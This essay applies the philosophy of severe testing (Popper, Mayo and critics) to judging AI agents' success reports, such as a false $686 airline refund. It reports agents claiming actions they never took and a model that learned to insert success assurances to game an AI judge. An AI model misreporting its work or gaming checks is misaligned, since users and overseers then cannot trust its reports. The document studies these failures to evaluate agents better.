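# Judging whether an AI agent's success report passed a severe test

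## What a success report is and what a check can show

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions with tools, such as editing files, running programs or updating a database. When it stops, it usually tells whoever set the task how things went. A statement that the task is done is a success report. The report often rests on a check, such as a test suite that passed, a database lookup or a reviewer's approval. Anyone who relies on the agent then has to decide how strongly the pass supports the report. It can be strong evidence or none at all, depending mostly on what the same check would have returned if the work had been missing or wrong.

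*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives an example of false success, a run in which the agent reports success but the task is not done. A customer asks an AI agent that handles customer service for an airline to change a flight. After some back and forth, the agent says it has updated the reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card, but the airline's database has no record of either.

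### Inside the airline conversation

Researchers study conversations like this one in simulated companies. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small airline with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and uses a language model to play the customer. The agent gets a policy document that says who may change which ticket and who may get a refund. It also gets thirteen tools, six of which can alter the database. It never sees the database directly. Each tool call returns data, a confirmation or an error.

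The trajectory is the full record of the agent's actions and of what its tools returned. Quite different trajectories could have produced the $686 message. The agent may never have called the tool that updates a reservation. It may have called the tool with a payment method that wasn't in the customer's profile, got an error, and carried on as if the update had succeeded. Or it may have changed somebody else's booking. The customer can't tell these apart because they see only the agent's messages.

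Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the trajectory from the outcome, which it defines as the state of the environment when the run ends. If an agent finishes by saying that a flight is booked, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

A success report doesn't have to be a sentence. Advani also studied AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated shopping, payment and email apps, where the agent writes "success" or "fail" into a status field. The agent fills in this field itself, just as it writes its closing message, even though the field looks more like a measurement.

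A failed task does not always produce a false report. The airline agent could have written that it was unable to process the refund and was passing the customer to a human colleague, which Advani calls an honest failure. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can describe an unfinished task accurately and can also give a wrong account of work that succeeded. Whether a report is accurate is therefore a separate question from whether the task is done, unless the report says only "it's done."

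### What counts as a check

A check is any procedure whose result someone offers as evidence that the task is done. Some checks are programs, some are other AI models that read the trajectory and give a verdict, and some are people. They can look at very different things. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, the successor to τ-bench, list five kinds. They don't run the $686 conversation through their list, but it is easy enough to work out what would happen:

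- A database check compares the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced. It fails, since the change and the refund are both missing.
- A status assertion tests one condition in the final state. "The reservation is on the new flight" fails. "The reservation exists" passes, and would have passed before the customer ever wrote in.
- A communication check looks for required information in the agent's messages. τ-bench does this by searching for literal strings. If the required string is "686", the check passes.
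- Action matching looks for the expected tool calls in the trajectory. It fails if the agent never made the call. If the agent made the right call and got an error back, a check that looks only for the call would pass.
- A natural language assertion is a plain sentence about the conversation, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue". The verdict here depends on who or what does the judging, and on whether the judge goes by the tool results or by the closing message.

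The same conversation, with its missing refund, can pass or fail depending on what is checked. τ-bench guards against this particular case by multiplying two results, so a run scores 1 only if the database is right and the messages contain what they should, and otherwise scores 0, as the $686 conversation does.

τ-bench is a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with checks attached, which people use to compare agents. The score is usually the share of runs that pass. Many benchmarks of this type look only at where things end up. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes the practice as final-state evaluation, a single yes-or-no comparison between the end state and a target state, and notes that it overlooks how the agent got there.

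### Four things that "it passed" can run together

A report that the agent finished and the check passed involves at least four separate things that are easy to mistake for one fact: what the agent says, what the check returned, what the check was meant to establish, and whether the task is done.

Suppose the airline runs only the communication check on the $686 conversation. The agent says the refund has gone through, but no refund exists. The check still passes because it tests only whether the customer was told the right amount, and the customer was. The check worked correctly, but it would be a mistake to conclude from its pass that the customer has been paid.

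Software work has the same gap, and it is harder to spot there because the evidence looks solid. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, a user wanted an agent to update a particular pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared body of code. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, all of which passed, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a branch in the main repository, while the pull request tracked a different branch in a contributor's own copy. The tests checked whether the merged code worked, not whether it had reached the right branch. The user discovered the mistake only by noticing that the pull request still showed conflicts.

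Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, makes finer distinctions, including one between requesting a check and the check reaching what it was supposed to examine. If the test program crashes before it gets to the test, Gao records the result as unknown rather than as a fail. Likewise, if the airline's database lookup times out, the airline has learned nothing about the refund and should not file the run under "no problems found".

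It also matters which version was checked. For its coding tasks, *AGIBenchmark* (2026) requires a passing test run on the workspace that the agent submits. An agent that edits the workspace after its last passing run does not meet this requirement.

### The four outcomes, and the false pass rate

Leaving aside the unknowns, a check either passes or fails, and the task is either done or not. That gives four possibilities.

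| | Task done | Task not done |
|---|---|---|
| **Check passes** | Right pass: the refund is in the database and the check passes | False pass: there is no refund and the check passes anyway |
| **Check fails** | False fail: the refund is in the database and the check fails anyway | Right fail: there is no refund and the check fails |

False success concerns what the agent said, so the $686 conversation is a false success whether or not anybody checks it. It is also a false pass only if somebody checks it and the check passes.

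Even careful checks give false passes. Yao and colleagues say that passing their own check may be necessary but not sufficient for success. Their example is an agent that processes a customer's return without first getting the explicit confirmation that the policy requires. The run passes because the final database is correct. This is a false pass if the task includes following the policy, but not if the task is only to return the item. Comparing final databases can't show whether the agent got the confirmation.

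False fails happen too. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer did. In another benchmark, a rigid check marked "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…". False fails waste effort and make agents look worse than they are, but false passes are the concern when deciding whether to believe a success report that comes with a pass.

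The false pass rate is how often a check passes when the task is not done, written P(pass | not done), where the bar means "given that". Suppose an airline finds 100 conversations in which the refund never reached the database. Searching the agent's messages for the refund amount gives a pass in 95 of them, a false pass rate of 95%. Looking up the payment record gives a pass in 2, perhaps because the lookup sometimes opens the wrong reservation, so its false pass rate is 2%. A log file records a pass from either check with the same word. A check's severity is one minus its false pass rate, so the text search has a severity of 5% and the lookup has a severity of 98%.

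The false pass rate depends only on runs in which the task is not done. A check that passes everything will agree with every true success report, so a team that tests it only on finished work will find no errors. To measure the rate, the team needs a set of runs that it knows, independently of the check, to be failures. The rate also differs from the share of *passing* runs in which the task is not done, because that share also depends on how often the agent does the task.

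The question to ask about any pass is whether the check would have failed if the agent had not done the task. The payment lookup almost certainly would have, but the text search hardly ever would, because an agent that wrongly believes it has paid out $686 will write "$686" just as an agent that really paid it out would.

### Who depends on the answer

The airline customer can't easily find out whether the report is true, because nobody outside the airline can look into its reservation database. A crash or a refusal would be visible, and the customer could call back, but a false success report makes the matter look settled. Under the τ-bench airline's policy, refunds after a cancellation take 5 to 7 business days to arrive. If the same delay applied to the $686, the customer would have no reason to worry for a week. In the telecom part of τ²-bench, by contrast, the customer holds a simulated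 phone and can see whether mobile data works again.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, sorted users' complaints about agents into 23 kinds of failure, one of which is an agent that "reports actions it never took". They write that users must currently either rely on the agent's report, which may be inaccurate, or go through the record of its actions themselves, which is slow. They also had 73 experienced users rate written scenarios of each kind, and users expected the failures that seemed more serious to be harder to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, and they rated what they expected to notice rather than what they had missed, so this is better evidence of what users worry about than of what they miss. Still, the refund case fits that worry. A false report can also mislead another agent. Agents that resume long tasks often start from a record of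 earlier sessions, and Yang and colleagues note that a false entry there can carry over into every later step.

People who evaluate agents face the same problem across many runs. If they give a run credit because the agent said it succeeded, the score measures the agent's statements. Some evaluations are now designed to prevent this. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) includes instructions for an AI judge under which a line such as "8 tests passing" counts as unverified until the judge has checked it. Under these instructions, passing tests are not enough to make a task complete, because someone may have weakened the tests or the tests may not cover the required behavior. *AGIBenchmark* scores the agent's final report separately from the state it leaves behind. In its travel task, the itinerary the agent sends to the traveler has to match the bookings it made, and a rule like this would catch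 the $686 message.

False passes probably matter most in training. Developers improve agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scored high. The score comes from a check, so a false pass receives the same score as a correct one. If announcing a refund is easier than issuing one, training will push the model toward announcing refunds without issuing them. Yang and colleagues point to a related case in Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools would return. It learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate.

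False fails can distort training as well. Anthropic recounts that METR, an organization that tests AI models, found misconfigured tasks in one of its own benchmarks. Agents were instructed to reach a stated score but had to exceed it to pass. As a result, models that ignored the stated goal did better than models that followed it, which failed. METR used the tasks only to measure models, but a developer who trained on them would have rewarded agents for disregarding instructions.

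## What makes a test severe

The philosopher of science Karl Popper is the main source of the idea that a pass counts only if the theory or claim being tested could easily have failed. He wanted scientists to attack their own theories, especially where they most expected to find faults. He accepted observations as support for a theory "only if these observations or experiments are severe tests of the theory".

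In *The Problem of Induction* (1953), Popper wrote that scientists accept a theory as long as it survives the severest tests they can design, but that it is "never inferred, in any sense, from the empirical evidence". His example was Newton's mechanics, which Einstein's theory replaced even though no theory had ever been more successful.

Popper advised people who must act not to "rely" on any theory, since nobody can show one to be true, but to prefer the best-tested theory as a basis for action. Frederick (2020), in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, argues that this advice clashes with the rest of Popper's philosophy, because it makes sense only if the best-tested theory will keep passing tests, and Popper had ruled out that inference. Whoever is right about Popper, an airline that wants to close a customer's case has to rely on something. It needs the passed test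 to be a reason to think the refund was made, and Popper's account doesn't provide that reason.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny* (2006) that Popper never showed how to tell a severe test from a feeble one, a problem she has spent some three decades trying to repair. On his formal account, a theory does well if it fits the data and its existing rivals don't predict them. The first theory proposed can meet that standard with hardly any testing, because it has no rivals. A rival that nobody has thought of yet might also predict the same data. Popper added that the data must come from "sincere efforts" to overthrow the theory, but admitted that nobody can formalize sincerity. Formalizing it wouldn't help much, because a programmer can sincerely try to break a piece of code with tests that never reach the broken part.

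### Two conditions and three inputs

Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, put a probability where Popper had put sincerity. On their definition, a claim H passes a severe test T with data x if two conditions hold:

- **S-1:** The data x agree with H.
- **S-2:** If H were false, T would very probably have produced a result that agrees with H less well than x does.

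Their informal example is a student who scores very high on a challenging exam. A student who has mastered the material would be expected to score that high, so S-1 holds. S-2 also holds if it would be extraordinary for a student who hadn't mastered most of the material to do so. On an exam where everybody gets a high score, S-1 would still hold but S-2 would not. Severity depends mostly on S-2, which concerns scores the student didn't get, so judging it requires knowing something about the exam as well as the result.

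Severity depends on three inputs, which Mayo and Spanos write as SEV(test, outcome, claim), and changing any of them can change the answer. A 97 on an easy exam is weaker evidence that a student knows the material than a 97 on a hard one. A 71 on the hard exam may still be a pass, but more students who don't know the material would get a 71 than a 97. The claim matters too, since a 97 in algebra hardly tests whether the student can do geometry. So calling a test suite severe isn't very informative unless you also specify the result and the claim.

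Mayo and Spanos also insist that severity belongs to the whole procedure, including the inference someone draws from it, and not to the claim. A claim that passed with severity 0.98 isn't necessarily 98% probable, because its probability also depends on the base rate, the share of such tasks that the agent actually completes. The procedure is whatever people actually did, so if someone reran an unreliable check until it passed, the severity to calculate is that of rerunning the check until it passes.

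### The weak requirement and the strong one

*Beyond Probabilism and Performance* (2018), the opening chapter of Mayo's book on statistical inference, separates a weak severity requirement from a strong one.

The weak requirement is only a prohibition. If a method was practically guaranteed to find agreement with a claim, and had little or no ability to find flaws in it, the agreement is not evidence for the claim. Mayo calls this "bad evidence, no test". The prohibition applies even if the method had a slim chance of an unfavorable result, as with the airline's text search, which passes 95 of 100 conversations with missing refunds.

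Such a pass isn't evidence that the refund is missing, either. Mayo and Spanos point out that a test can have low severity for both a claim and its denial. The airline has learned almost nothing about the refund and needs a different check.

The strong requirement also lets a pass count as evidence for a claim, if the test was highly capable of finding flaws in the claim. Mayo's example is her own weight. Before a trip to Britain, she weighs herself on three scales, which nearly agree and all register the extra three pounds when she holds three one-pound books. When she comes back, all three show a gain of four to five pounds, and the books weigh the same as before. It would be a bizarre coincidence if scales that work on objects of known weight all went wrong on the one object whose weight she doesn't know.

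That argument depends in good part on the books, because they show that the scales register a small difference that Mayo knew was there. A planted fault is an error that someone deliberately puts into a piece of work to see whether a check detects it. It can test a check on an agent in the same way that the books test the scales.

Popper accepted something close to the weak requirement but rejected the strong one. Readers who agree with him can still use the weak requirement to rule out bad passes, and Mayo thinks it is very useful even on its own.

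### Ms Rosy

Mayo and Spanos work through a case in which a single result is a good test of some claims and a poor test of others. Someone takes 100 measurements of a quantity, such as the concentration of lead in people's blood. Individual measurements have a standard deviation of 2, so their average has a standard error of 2/√100, or 0.2. The null hypothesis is that the true mean is no higher than 12. The test rejects it only if the sample mean is more than 1.96 standard errors above 12, which is about 12.4.

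The sample mean is 12.3, which is below the cutoff, so the test accepts the null hypothesis. A Ms Rosy then claims that the true mean is at most 12.1, or no more than 0.1 above 12.

To find the severity, suppose her claim is just barely false, with the true mean slightly above 12.1. A worse result for her claim would be a sample mean above 12.3. Since 12.3 is one standard error above 12.1, 100 measurements would give a worse result about 16% of the time, so her claim passes with severity 0.16. The other 84% of the time, an excess of 0.1 would produce a result at least as reassuring as the one she got.

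The claim that the true mean is at most 13 is much weaker. If the true mean were 13, a sample mean of 12.3 would be three and a half standard errors below it. Almost any sample would have had a higher mean, so the severity is 0.9997.

| Claim about the true mean | Where 12.3 lies relative to that limit | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| At most 12.1 | 1 standard error above | 0.16 |
| At most 12.2 | 0.5 standard errors above | 0.31 |
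| At most 12.63 | 1.65 standard errors below | 0.95 |
| At most 13 | 3.5 standard errors below | 0.9997 |

The test and the data are the same in every row, and so is the verdict, "accept". Someone who hears only the verdict can't tell that the result is good evidence against an excess of 1 but poor evidence against an excess of 0.1. Mayo and Spanos want anyone who reports a test to also say which errors it probed badly.

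### Power and long-run reliability

Severity, which is easily confused with power, depends on the actual result. Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis if the true value is some particular alternative, so people can calculate it before they have any data. In the example above, the power against a true mean of 12.2 is 0.169, whatever the result. Suppose one laboratory gets a sample mean of 11.8 and another gets 12.39. Both accept the null hypothesis, but the claim that the true mean is at most 12.2 passes with severity 0.977 in the first laboratory and 0.171 in the second. When a test accepts the null hypothesis, power gives only the lowest severity with which such a claim could pass.

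After a rejection, the relation reverses. A very sensitive test rejects for small discrepancies as well as large ones, so its rejection is poor evidence of a large one. By contrast, an alarm that hardly ever goes off for anything short of a large fire gives good reason to suspect one when it sounds. Many people reason the other way, a mistake that *How not to turn power on its head* (2026), a post on Mayo's blog, describes as supposing that a test provides poor evidence of discrepancies it has low power to detect.

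Rochefort-Maranda (2017), in *A Paradoxical Feature of the Severity Measure of Evidence*, thinks that severity itself goes wrong when a test with very low power gives a significant result. Such a result occurs only when the data are odd under both hypotheses, and greatly exaggerated differences then get high severity scores. Mayo and Spanos have a partial answer, since they also ask for tests of the statistical model's assumptions, and data that look odd under every hypothesis are a good reason to run those tests. But such data can also occur by chance when the model is correct, and the severity formula has no way to detect this.

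Severity also differs from long-run reliability. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed much of the standard theory of statistical tests, described a test as a rule for behavior. Someone who follows a good rule can be confident that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong". In the exam example, a teacher who always takes such scores as a sign of mastery will seldom be wrong. Mayo and Spanos want the score to show something about this particular student. Mayo makes the same point with the scales, since nobody would say that the weighing procedure is rarely wrong over many trips but reveals nothing about her weight today.

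When an agent is checked by a mix of tests, the overall error rate can be a poor guide to the severity of the test behind a particular pass. Suppose the airline runs its payment lookup on nine conversations in ten and, to save money, only the text search on the tenth, choosing at random. With the false pass rates given earlier, 2% for the lookup and 95% for the search, the combined procedure passes about 11% of the conversations in which the refund is missing. But the airline can look up which check it ran for any one pass, and the severity is then either 98% or 5%, even if the 11% average might look tolerable on a yearly report. Mayo and Spanos mention that a severity requirement gives good reason to distrust mixed tests of this general sort.

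The long-run figure is still useful when people have to screen huge numbers of cases. Mayo agrees that performance is what counts there, as when physicists choose a few particle collisions to record from tens of millions. An airline planning its budget for human reviewers is in a similar position, but a customer waiting for $686 is not, because that customer is concerned with a single case.

### Severity for a check on an agent

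Mayo (2024), in *Severity as a basic concept in philosophy of statistics*, says that the concept applies to any problem-solving method that can err, formal or informal. Mayo and Spanos wrote about statistical tests, but the concept carries over to AI agents with little change. The claim is that the task is done, and the outcome is a pass. A pass agrees with the claim, so S-1 holds. Only a fail would have agreed with it less, so S-2 depends on how probable a fail was if the task wasn't done, which is one minus the false pass rate.

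When a check has only two possible results, severity and power are the same number, because a run cannot pass by a wide margin. They can differ when the check returns a score. Suppose an AI judge scores each run from 0 to 100, with a pass mark of 70. The airline gives it 100 runs that are known failures. Twenty of them score 70 or more, and one scores 98 or more. If the log records only "pass", it supports a severity of 80% for any passing run. If the log keeps the scores, a run that scored 98 has a severity of 99%, and one that scored 70 has a severity of 80%. Recording only "pass" hides that difference, just as recording only "accept" did for the two laboratories.

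As in the Ms Rosy example, severity depends on the claim being tested. A pass from the text search has a severity of only 5% for the claim that the refund exists, but close to 100% for the claim that the agent mentioned the amount.

### The objection that "not done" is too many things

Severity depends on how a test would have turned out if the claim were false, and most claims can be false in more ways than anyone can list. Philosophers call the full set of alternatives the catch-all. Uchii argues in *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* that the catch-all has no definite error probability unless one assigns a probability to each alternative, which Mayo's approach was supposed to avoid.

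Uchii illustrates this with five coins whose chances of landing heads are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. Someone picks one at random and tosses it, and it lands heads. The probability of heads is 0.5 for the fair coin and also 0.5 averaged over the other four, so the toss fits "the coin is fair" and "the coin isn't fair" equally well. Uchii says the same would be true of any other result, but that is wrong, because the probability of two heads in a row is 0.25 for the fair coin and about 0.41 averaged over the rest. The underlying point still holds, because the average depends on how often each coin gets picked.

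According to Uchii, Mayo answers that "the claim is false" has a specific meaning within a particular experiment, such as that a quantity is above some limit rather than below it. She adds that severity must be high against each alternative taken singly, not against an average of them. This fits her view that inquiry uses separate tests for separate mistakes. Mayo and Spanos (2011), in *Error Statistics*, list spurious correlations, wrong parameter values and wrong causes among these mistakes. Uchii replies that Mayo has changed her definition, and that the new version works only if people know all the alternatives in advance.

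Mayo's answer succeeds in cases like Ms Rosy's. The claim that the mean is at most 13 can be false in infinitely many ways, since the true mean could be 13.1, 14 or 200. But the closer the true mean is to 13, the harder the error is to detect. A test that would very probably expose an error right at the limit would be even more likely to expose any larger one, so a single calculation covers them all.

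An agent's failures have no such order. Suppose an airline has 100 conversations in which the customer didn't get the refund. In 90 the agent never issued it, and in 10 the agent sent it to the wrong card. A lookup that compares only the amount will fail the 90 and pass the 10, so its false pass rate is 10%. This average is a real frequency, because agents, unlike theories of physics, produce many failures that people can count. But it holds only for this mix of failures. If half of the next version's failures are refunds sent to the wrong card, the rate rises to 50% even though the check hasn't changed.

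If the airline followed Mayo's answer, it would report two severity figures, 100% against refunds that the agent never issued and zero against refunds to the wrong card. These figures don't change when the mix of failures changes. But they don't cover kinds of failure that nobody at the airline has thought of, and Uchii's complaint still applies to those.

### How far piecemeal tests reach

In *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety*, the philosopher John Roberts doubts that tests of specified errors can reach the claims people care about most. He starts with Newton's theory of gravity. For every test that Newton's theory passed, Einstein's predicts the same result, within the precision of the time. So if Einstein's theory is true, Newton's was very likely to pass those tests despite being false, and none of them was severe by Mayo's definition. This holds even though nobody had thought of Einstein's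 theory yet. Roberts extends the argument to any theory about the whole universe, because one can always describe a rival that agrees with it everywhere people have looked and differs from it somewhere else.

Mayo responds that scientists can still test smaller claims severely and so learn which errors a theory is free of. Roberts examines this response using the 1919 eclipse expeditions, which photographed stars near the sun to see whether its gravity bends their light as Einstein predicted. He lists six claims the photographs might have tested. The first is Einstein's theory itself. The fifth is that light passing the edge of the sun during that eclipse was bent by about 1.75 arcseconds. The sixth is only that the apparent positions of certain stars differed by about that much between two sets of photographs.

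Roberts thinks that only the sixth could get a severe test without relying on large untested assumptions. Even the fifth requires assuming that nothing else bent the light, such as a dust cloud acting as a lens, and nobody can test for every such thing. But the sixth has very little bearing on Einstein's theory.

Claims about agents fall at different points on this scale. The claim that the database holds a $686 refund to a particular card is small and local, the kind that worries Roberts least. His recipe fits the universal claim that a program works for every possible input, because some possible program will always give the right answer on every input in the test suite and a wrong answer on another.

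His remedy is to state the assumptions and treat severity as relative to them. He warns that with the right assumptions one could severely test almost anything. He therefore prefers assumptions that could themselves be shown false, for instance because they allow several independent measurements of the same quantity, which might have disagreed. An airline could say that its lookup would have exposed a missing refund, assuming that the lookup opened the right reservation and read the live database. A colleague can then check both assumptions.

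A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Mayo's 2018 book makes the related objection that severe tests of the parts don't add up to a severe test of the whole. The reviewer appeals to the rule that a combination of statements can't be more probable than any one of them. For example, ten independent statements that are each 95% probable have only about a 60% chance of all being true.

Pass/fail checks preserve severity better. Suppose a task has ten requirements, each with its own check that fails at least 95% of the time when the agent hasn't met that requirement, whatever happened with the other nine. If the task isn't done, the agent has missed at least one requirement. The check for that requirement passes at most 5% of the time, so all ten checks pass together at most 5% of the time. The severity for the whole task is therefore at least 95%. This holds only if the ten requirements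 cover the whole task, which passing all ten checks can't establish.

### The objection from larger samples

Statisticians usually want a method to settle on the right answer as data accumulate. In *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, the philosopher Clark Glymour shows that power does this but severity doesn't always. If the true mean is a fixed amount above 12, the test's power, or the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis, climbs toward 1 as the sample grows, because the test statistic tends to get larger while the cutoff stays the same. Severity has no fixed cutoff. It compares the observed result with the other results that a given true mean could have produced, and all of these shift together as the sample grows.

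Suppose someone claims that the true mean is above 12.2 when it is exactly 12.2. Glymour proves that, at any sample size, the severity with which this claim passes is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Someone who accepts every claim that reaches a severity of 0.95 will therefore wrongly accept this one 5% of the time. Glymour proposes raising the required severity toward 1 as samples get larger, but no single schedule suits every case, because the required severity must rise faster for alternatives close to the null hypothesis.

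The proof that "severity does not converge" is correct, but it covers only the case where the true value lies exactly on the boundary of the claim. Away from the boundary, severity does converge. Suppose the true mean and the sample mean are both 12. By Mayo and Spanos's formula, Ms Rosy's "at most 12.1" then passes with severity 0.69 on 100 measurements, 0.98 on 1,600, and practically 1 on 10,000. If both means are 12.3, the severity of her claim drops from 0.16 on 100 measurements to less than 0.0001 on 1,600. The objection therefore applies only to borderline cases, where the error rate stays constant, as it also does in ordinary significance tests with a fixed cutoff.

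The objection barely applies to a single pass on a single task, because there is no growing sample. It matters more when estimating how often an agent succeeds. If an agent's true success rate is exactly 90%, an evaluator who requires a severity of 0.95 will wrongly conclude about one time in twenty that the rate is higher, and running more tasks won't make this error less frequent. Requiring a higher severity will, but the evaluator will then miss more agents whose success rate is slightly above 90%.

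## How severity differs from the probability that the task was done

Once a check has passed, the probability that the task was done depends on the base rate as well as the severity. If the severity is 80%, that probability can be far above or far below 80%, though the two are easy to confuse. Philosophers have argued since the 1990s about whether severity or this probability measures evidence. Their examples are mostly medical tests and school exams, which have much the same structure as a check on an agent.

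### One check, two agents

Take a check that passes 95% of finished work and 20% of unfinished work, so that its severity is 80%. An airline uses it on two agents. The stronger one completes 70% of its tasks and the weaker one completes 10%. Out of 1,000 runs by each agent, the airline should expect roughly these counts:

| | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task done, check passes | 665 of 700 | 95 of 100 |
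| Task not done, check passes | 60 of 300 | 180 of 900 |
| All passes | 725 | 275 |
| Share of passes in which the task is done | 92% | 35% |

The check is equally severe in both columns, but most of the weaker agent's passes are false. The check passes a fifth of unfinished tasks, and the weaker agent leaves so many unfinished that these false passes outnumber the tasks it finished.

The general formula is Bayes' theorem. With *b* for the base rate:

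P(done | pass) = *b* × P(pass | done) ÷ [*b* × P(pass | done) + (1 − *b*) × P(pass | not done)]

For the weaker agent, the probability that the task was done, given a pass, is 0.10 × 0.95 ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.20), or about 35%. At a base rate of 50% it would be 83%, close enough to the severity of 80% that the two are easy to confuse. The check's false pass rate would have to drop from 20% to about 1% for the weaker agent's passes to be as trustworthy as the stronger agent's.

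### What other accounts of evidence make of a pass

Bayesians treat probability as a degree of belief and use Bayes' theorem to update it. The probability before the result is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) gives the Bayesian view that a result supports, or confirms, a claim if and only if it raises the claim's probability. If the base rates serve as priors, a pass confirms "the task is done" for both agents, raising its probability from 70% to 92% for one and from 10% to 35% for the other.

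Confirmation in this sense can be very slight. The airline's text search passes 95% of the conversations in which the refund is missing. If it passes 99% of those in which the refund exists, a pass raises the probability that the refund exists from 70% to 71%, which counts as confirmation but is too small a gain to justify running the search.

On a stricter view, evidence must give someone good reason to believe the claim, which requires a high posterior probability. By that standard, the stronger agent's pass is evidence but the weaker agent's isn't, because the weaker agent's task is still probably unfinished. But the posterior can be high even when the check barely changed it. If an agent completes 95% of its refunds, the probability that a refund exists is still about 95% after the text search passes.

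The likelihood ratio leaves out the base rate. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, so for a pass on the example check it is 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75. Bayesians call this ratio a Bayes factor and multiply the prior odds by it. The stronger agent's odds rise from 7:3 to about 11:1, and the weaker agent's from 1:9 to about 1:2. On the conventional scale that van Dongen and colleagues reproduce, a factor of 3 to 10 is moderate evidence, 10 to 30 is strong, and above 100 is extreme. Likelihoodists such as the statistician Richard Royall use the ratio itself as the measure of evidence, without priors.

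Here are four checks at a base rate of 70%. The "fussy check" is one that fails most good work.

| Check | Passes done work | Passes undone work | Severity | Likelihood ratio | P(done given a pass) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example check | 95% | 20% | 80% | 4.75 | 92% |
| Fussy check | 25% | 20% | 80% | 1.25 | 74% |
| Text search | 99% | 95% | 5% | 1.04 | 71% |
| Payment lookup | 99% | 2% | 98% | 49.5 | 99% |

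The fussy check is exactly as severe as the example check, but a pass from it is very weak evidence that the task was done, because it passes 25% of finished work and 20% of unfinished work. Severity's other condition, that the result agree with the claim, doesn't exclude the fussy check. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) says that she and Spanos require only that the result be more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. Anyone who reports a check's severity should therefore also report how often the check passes finished work.

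A high likelihood ratio, on the other hand, guarantees high severity. No check passes more than 100% of finished work, so if a pass has a ratio of 20, the false pass rate is at most 1 in 20 and the severity is at least 95%. Mayo accepts this kind of bound when there are exactly two precise hypotheses, both fixed in advance, and one must be true. She objects that most comparisons leave out other possibilities. Her example, borrowed from van Dongen and colleagues, compares "90% of swans are white" with "all swans are black". A single white swan makes the ratio infinite, but it hardly shows that the figure is 90% rather than 30%. Similarly, if an airline compares "the refund is done" only with "the agent never issued it", a lookup that checks the amount will give a very high ratio even if the agent sent the money to the wrong card.

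### Howson's disease test

The philosopher Colin Howson thought that cases like the weaker agent's refute Mayo's whole account. In *Error Probabilities in Error* (1997), he claimed to show with a simple counterexample that her rule of inference is unsound. Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, restates the argument with a test for a disease that one person in 1,000 has. The test misses 5% of the people who have the disease and wrongly flags 5% of those who don't. A randomly chosen person tests positive.

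Of 100,000 people, 100 have the disease and 95 of those test positive. So do 4,995 of the 99,900 healthy people. Only 95 of the 5,090 positives are therefore real, or about 1.9%. Yet the claim that this person has the disease seems to have passed a test with a severity of 95%. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of answering "95%" when somebody asks how probable the disease is. Howson charges the whole of classical statistics, the tradition of significance tests and error rates that Mayo builds on, with making it. In Dethier's reconstruction the argument runs as follows:

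1. Classical statistics recommends a hypothesis test to decide whether this person has the disease.
2. If it does, it recommends believing that the person has the disease, because a positive result would be very improbable for a healthy person.
3. The probability that the person has the disease is about 0.02.
4. A theory that recommends believing something so improbable is unsound.
5. Therefore classical statistics is unsound.

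Likelihoodists have as much reason to worry about such examples as Mayo does. Spanos (2010), in *Is Frequentist Testing Vulnerable to the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, discusses a more extreme one from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The disease affects 1 person in 10 million, and the test detects 80% of cases and wrongly flags 2 in 100,000 healthy people. After a positive result, the probability of disease is only 0.4%, even though the likelihood ratio is 40,000 and the severity is 99.998%, if one minus the false positive rate counts as severity.

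Mayo rejects the first premise. In classical statistics, a hypothesis concerns a fixed but unknown feature of the process that produces the data, such as the share of a population that has a disease. "This person has the disease" concerns one draw from a population whose makeup is already known, and classical statisticians handle such draws with ordinary probability. Dethier finds the same distinction in the work of the tradition's founders and in current textbooks, and concludes that Mayo is clearly right. Howson anticipated this objection and replied that the example meets the conditions for a severe test regardless of what the claim is called. Dethier answers that bad results in cases a rule was never meant for do not make the rule unsound.

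This defense creates a problem for anyone who wants to apply severity to AI agents. Spanos argues that the disease test isn't a statistical test, because it has a single observation and no unknown quantity, and its false positive rate is a probability relating two events, not the error probability of a procedure. The claim that one particular refund is in the database looks very similar, so on his view a false pass rate wouldn't yield a severity in the strict sense.

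Mayo (1997), in *Response to Howson and Laudan*, turns a claim about one student into a statistical hypothesis by having it specify the student's probability of passing an exam. The probability is 1 if the student is ready for college and 0.05 if not. In the same way, an agent's claim that "the task is done" becomes "the check passes with probability 0.95", and "the task is not done" becomes "the check passes with probability 0.20". Calling 80% the severity of the example check depends on this kind of conversion, which Mayo makes and Spanos would probably resist.

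### Achinstein's version

Achinstein makes a subtler complaint, without accusing anyone of a fallacy. In *Induction and Severe Testing*, Achinstein (2010) agrees with Mayo that whether something is evidence for a claim is an objective, empirical fact. But he thinks evidence should supply a good reason to believe the claim, and he can't see how a severe test supplies one if nobody will say how probable the claim is afterwards. As Dethier lays out the argument, classical methods give only error probabilities, which can differ widely from the posterior probabilities people care about, so these methods don't give people what they care about.

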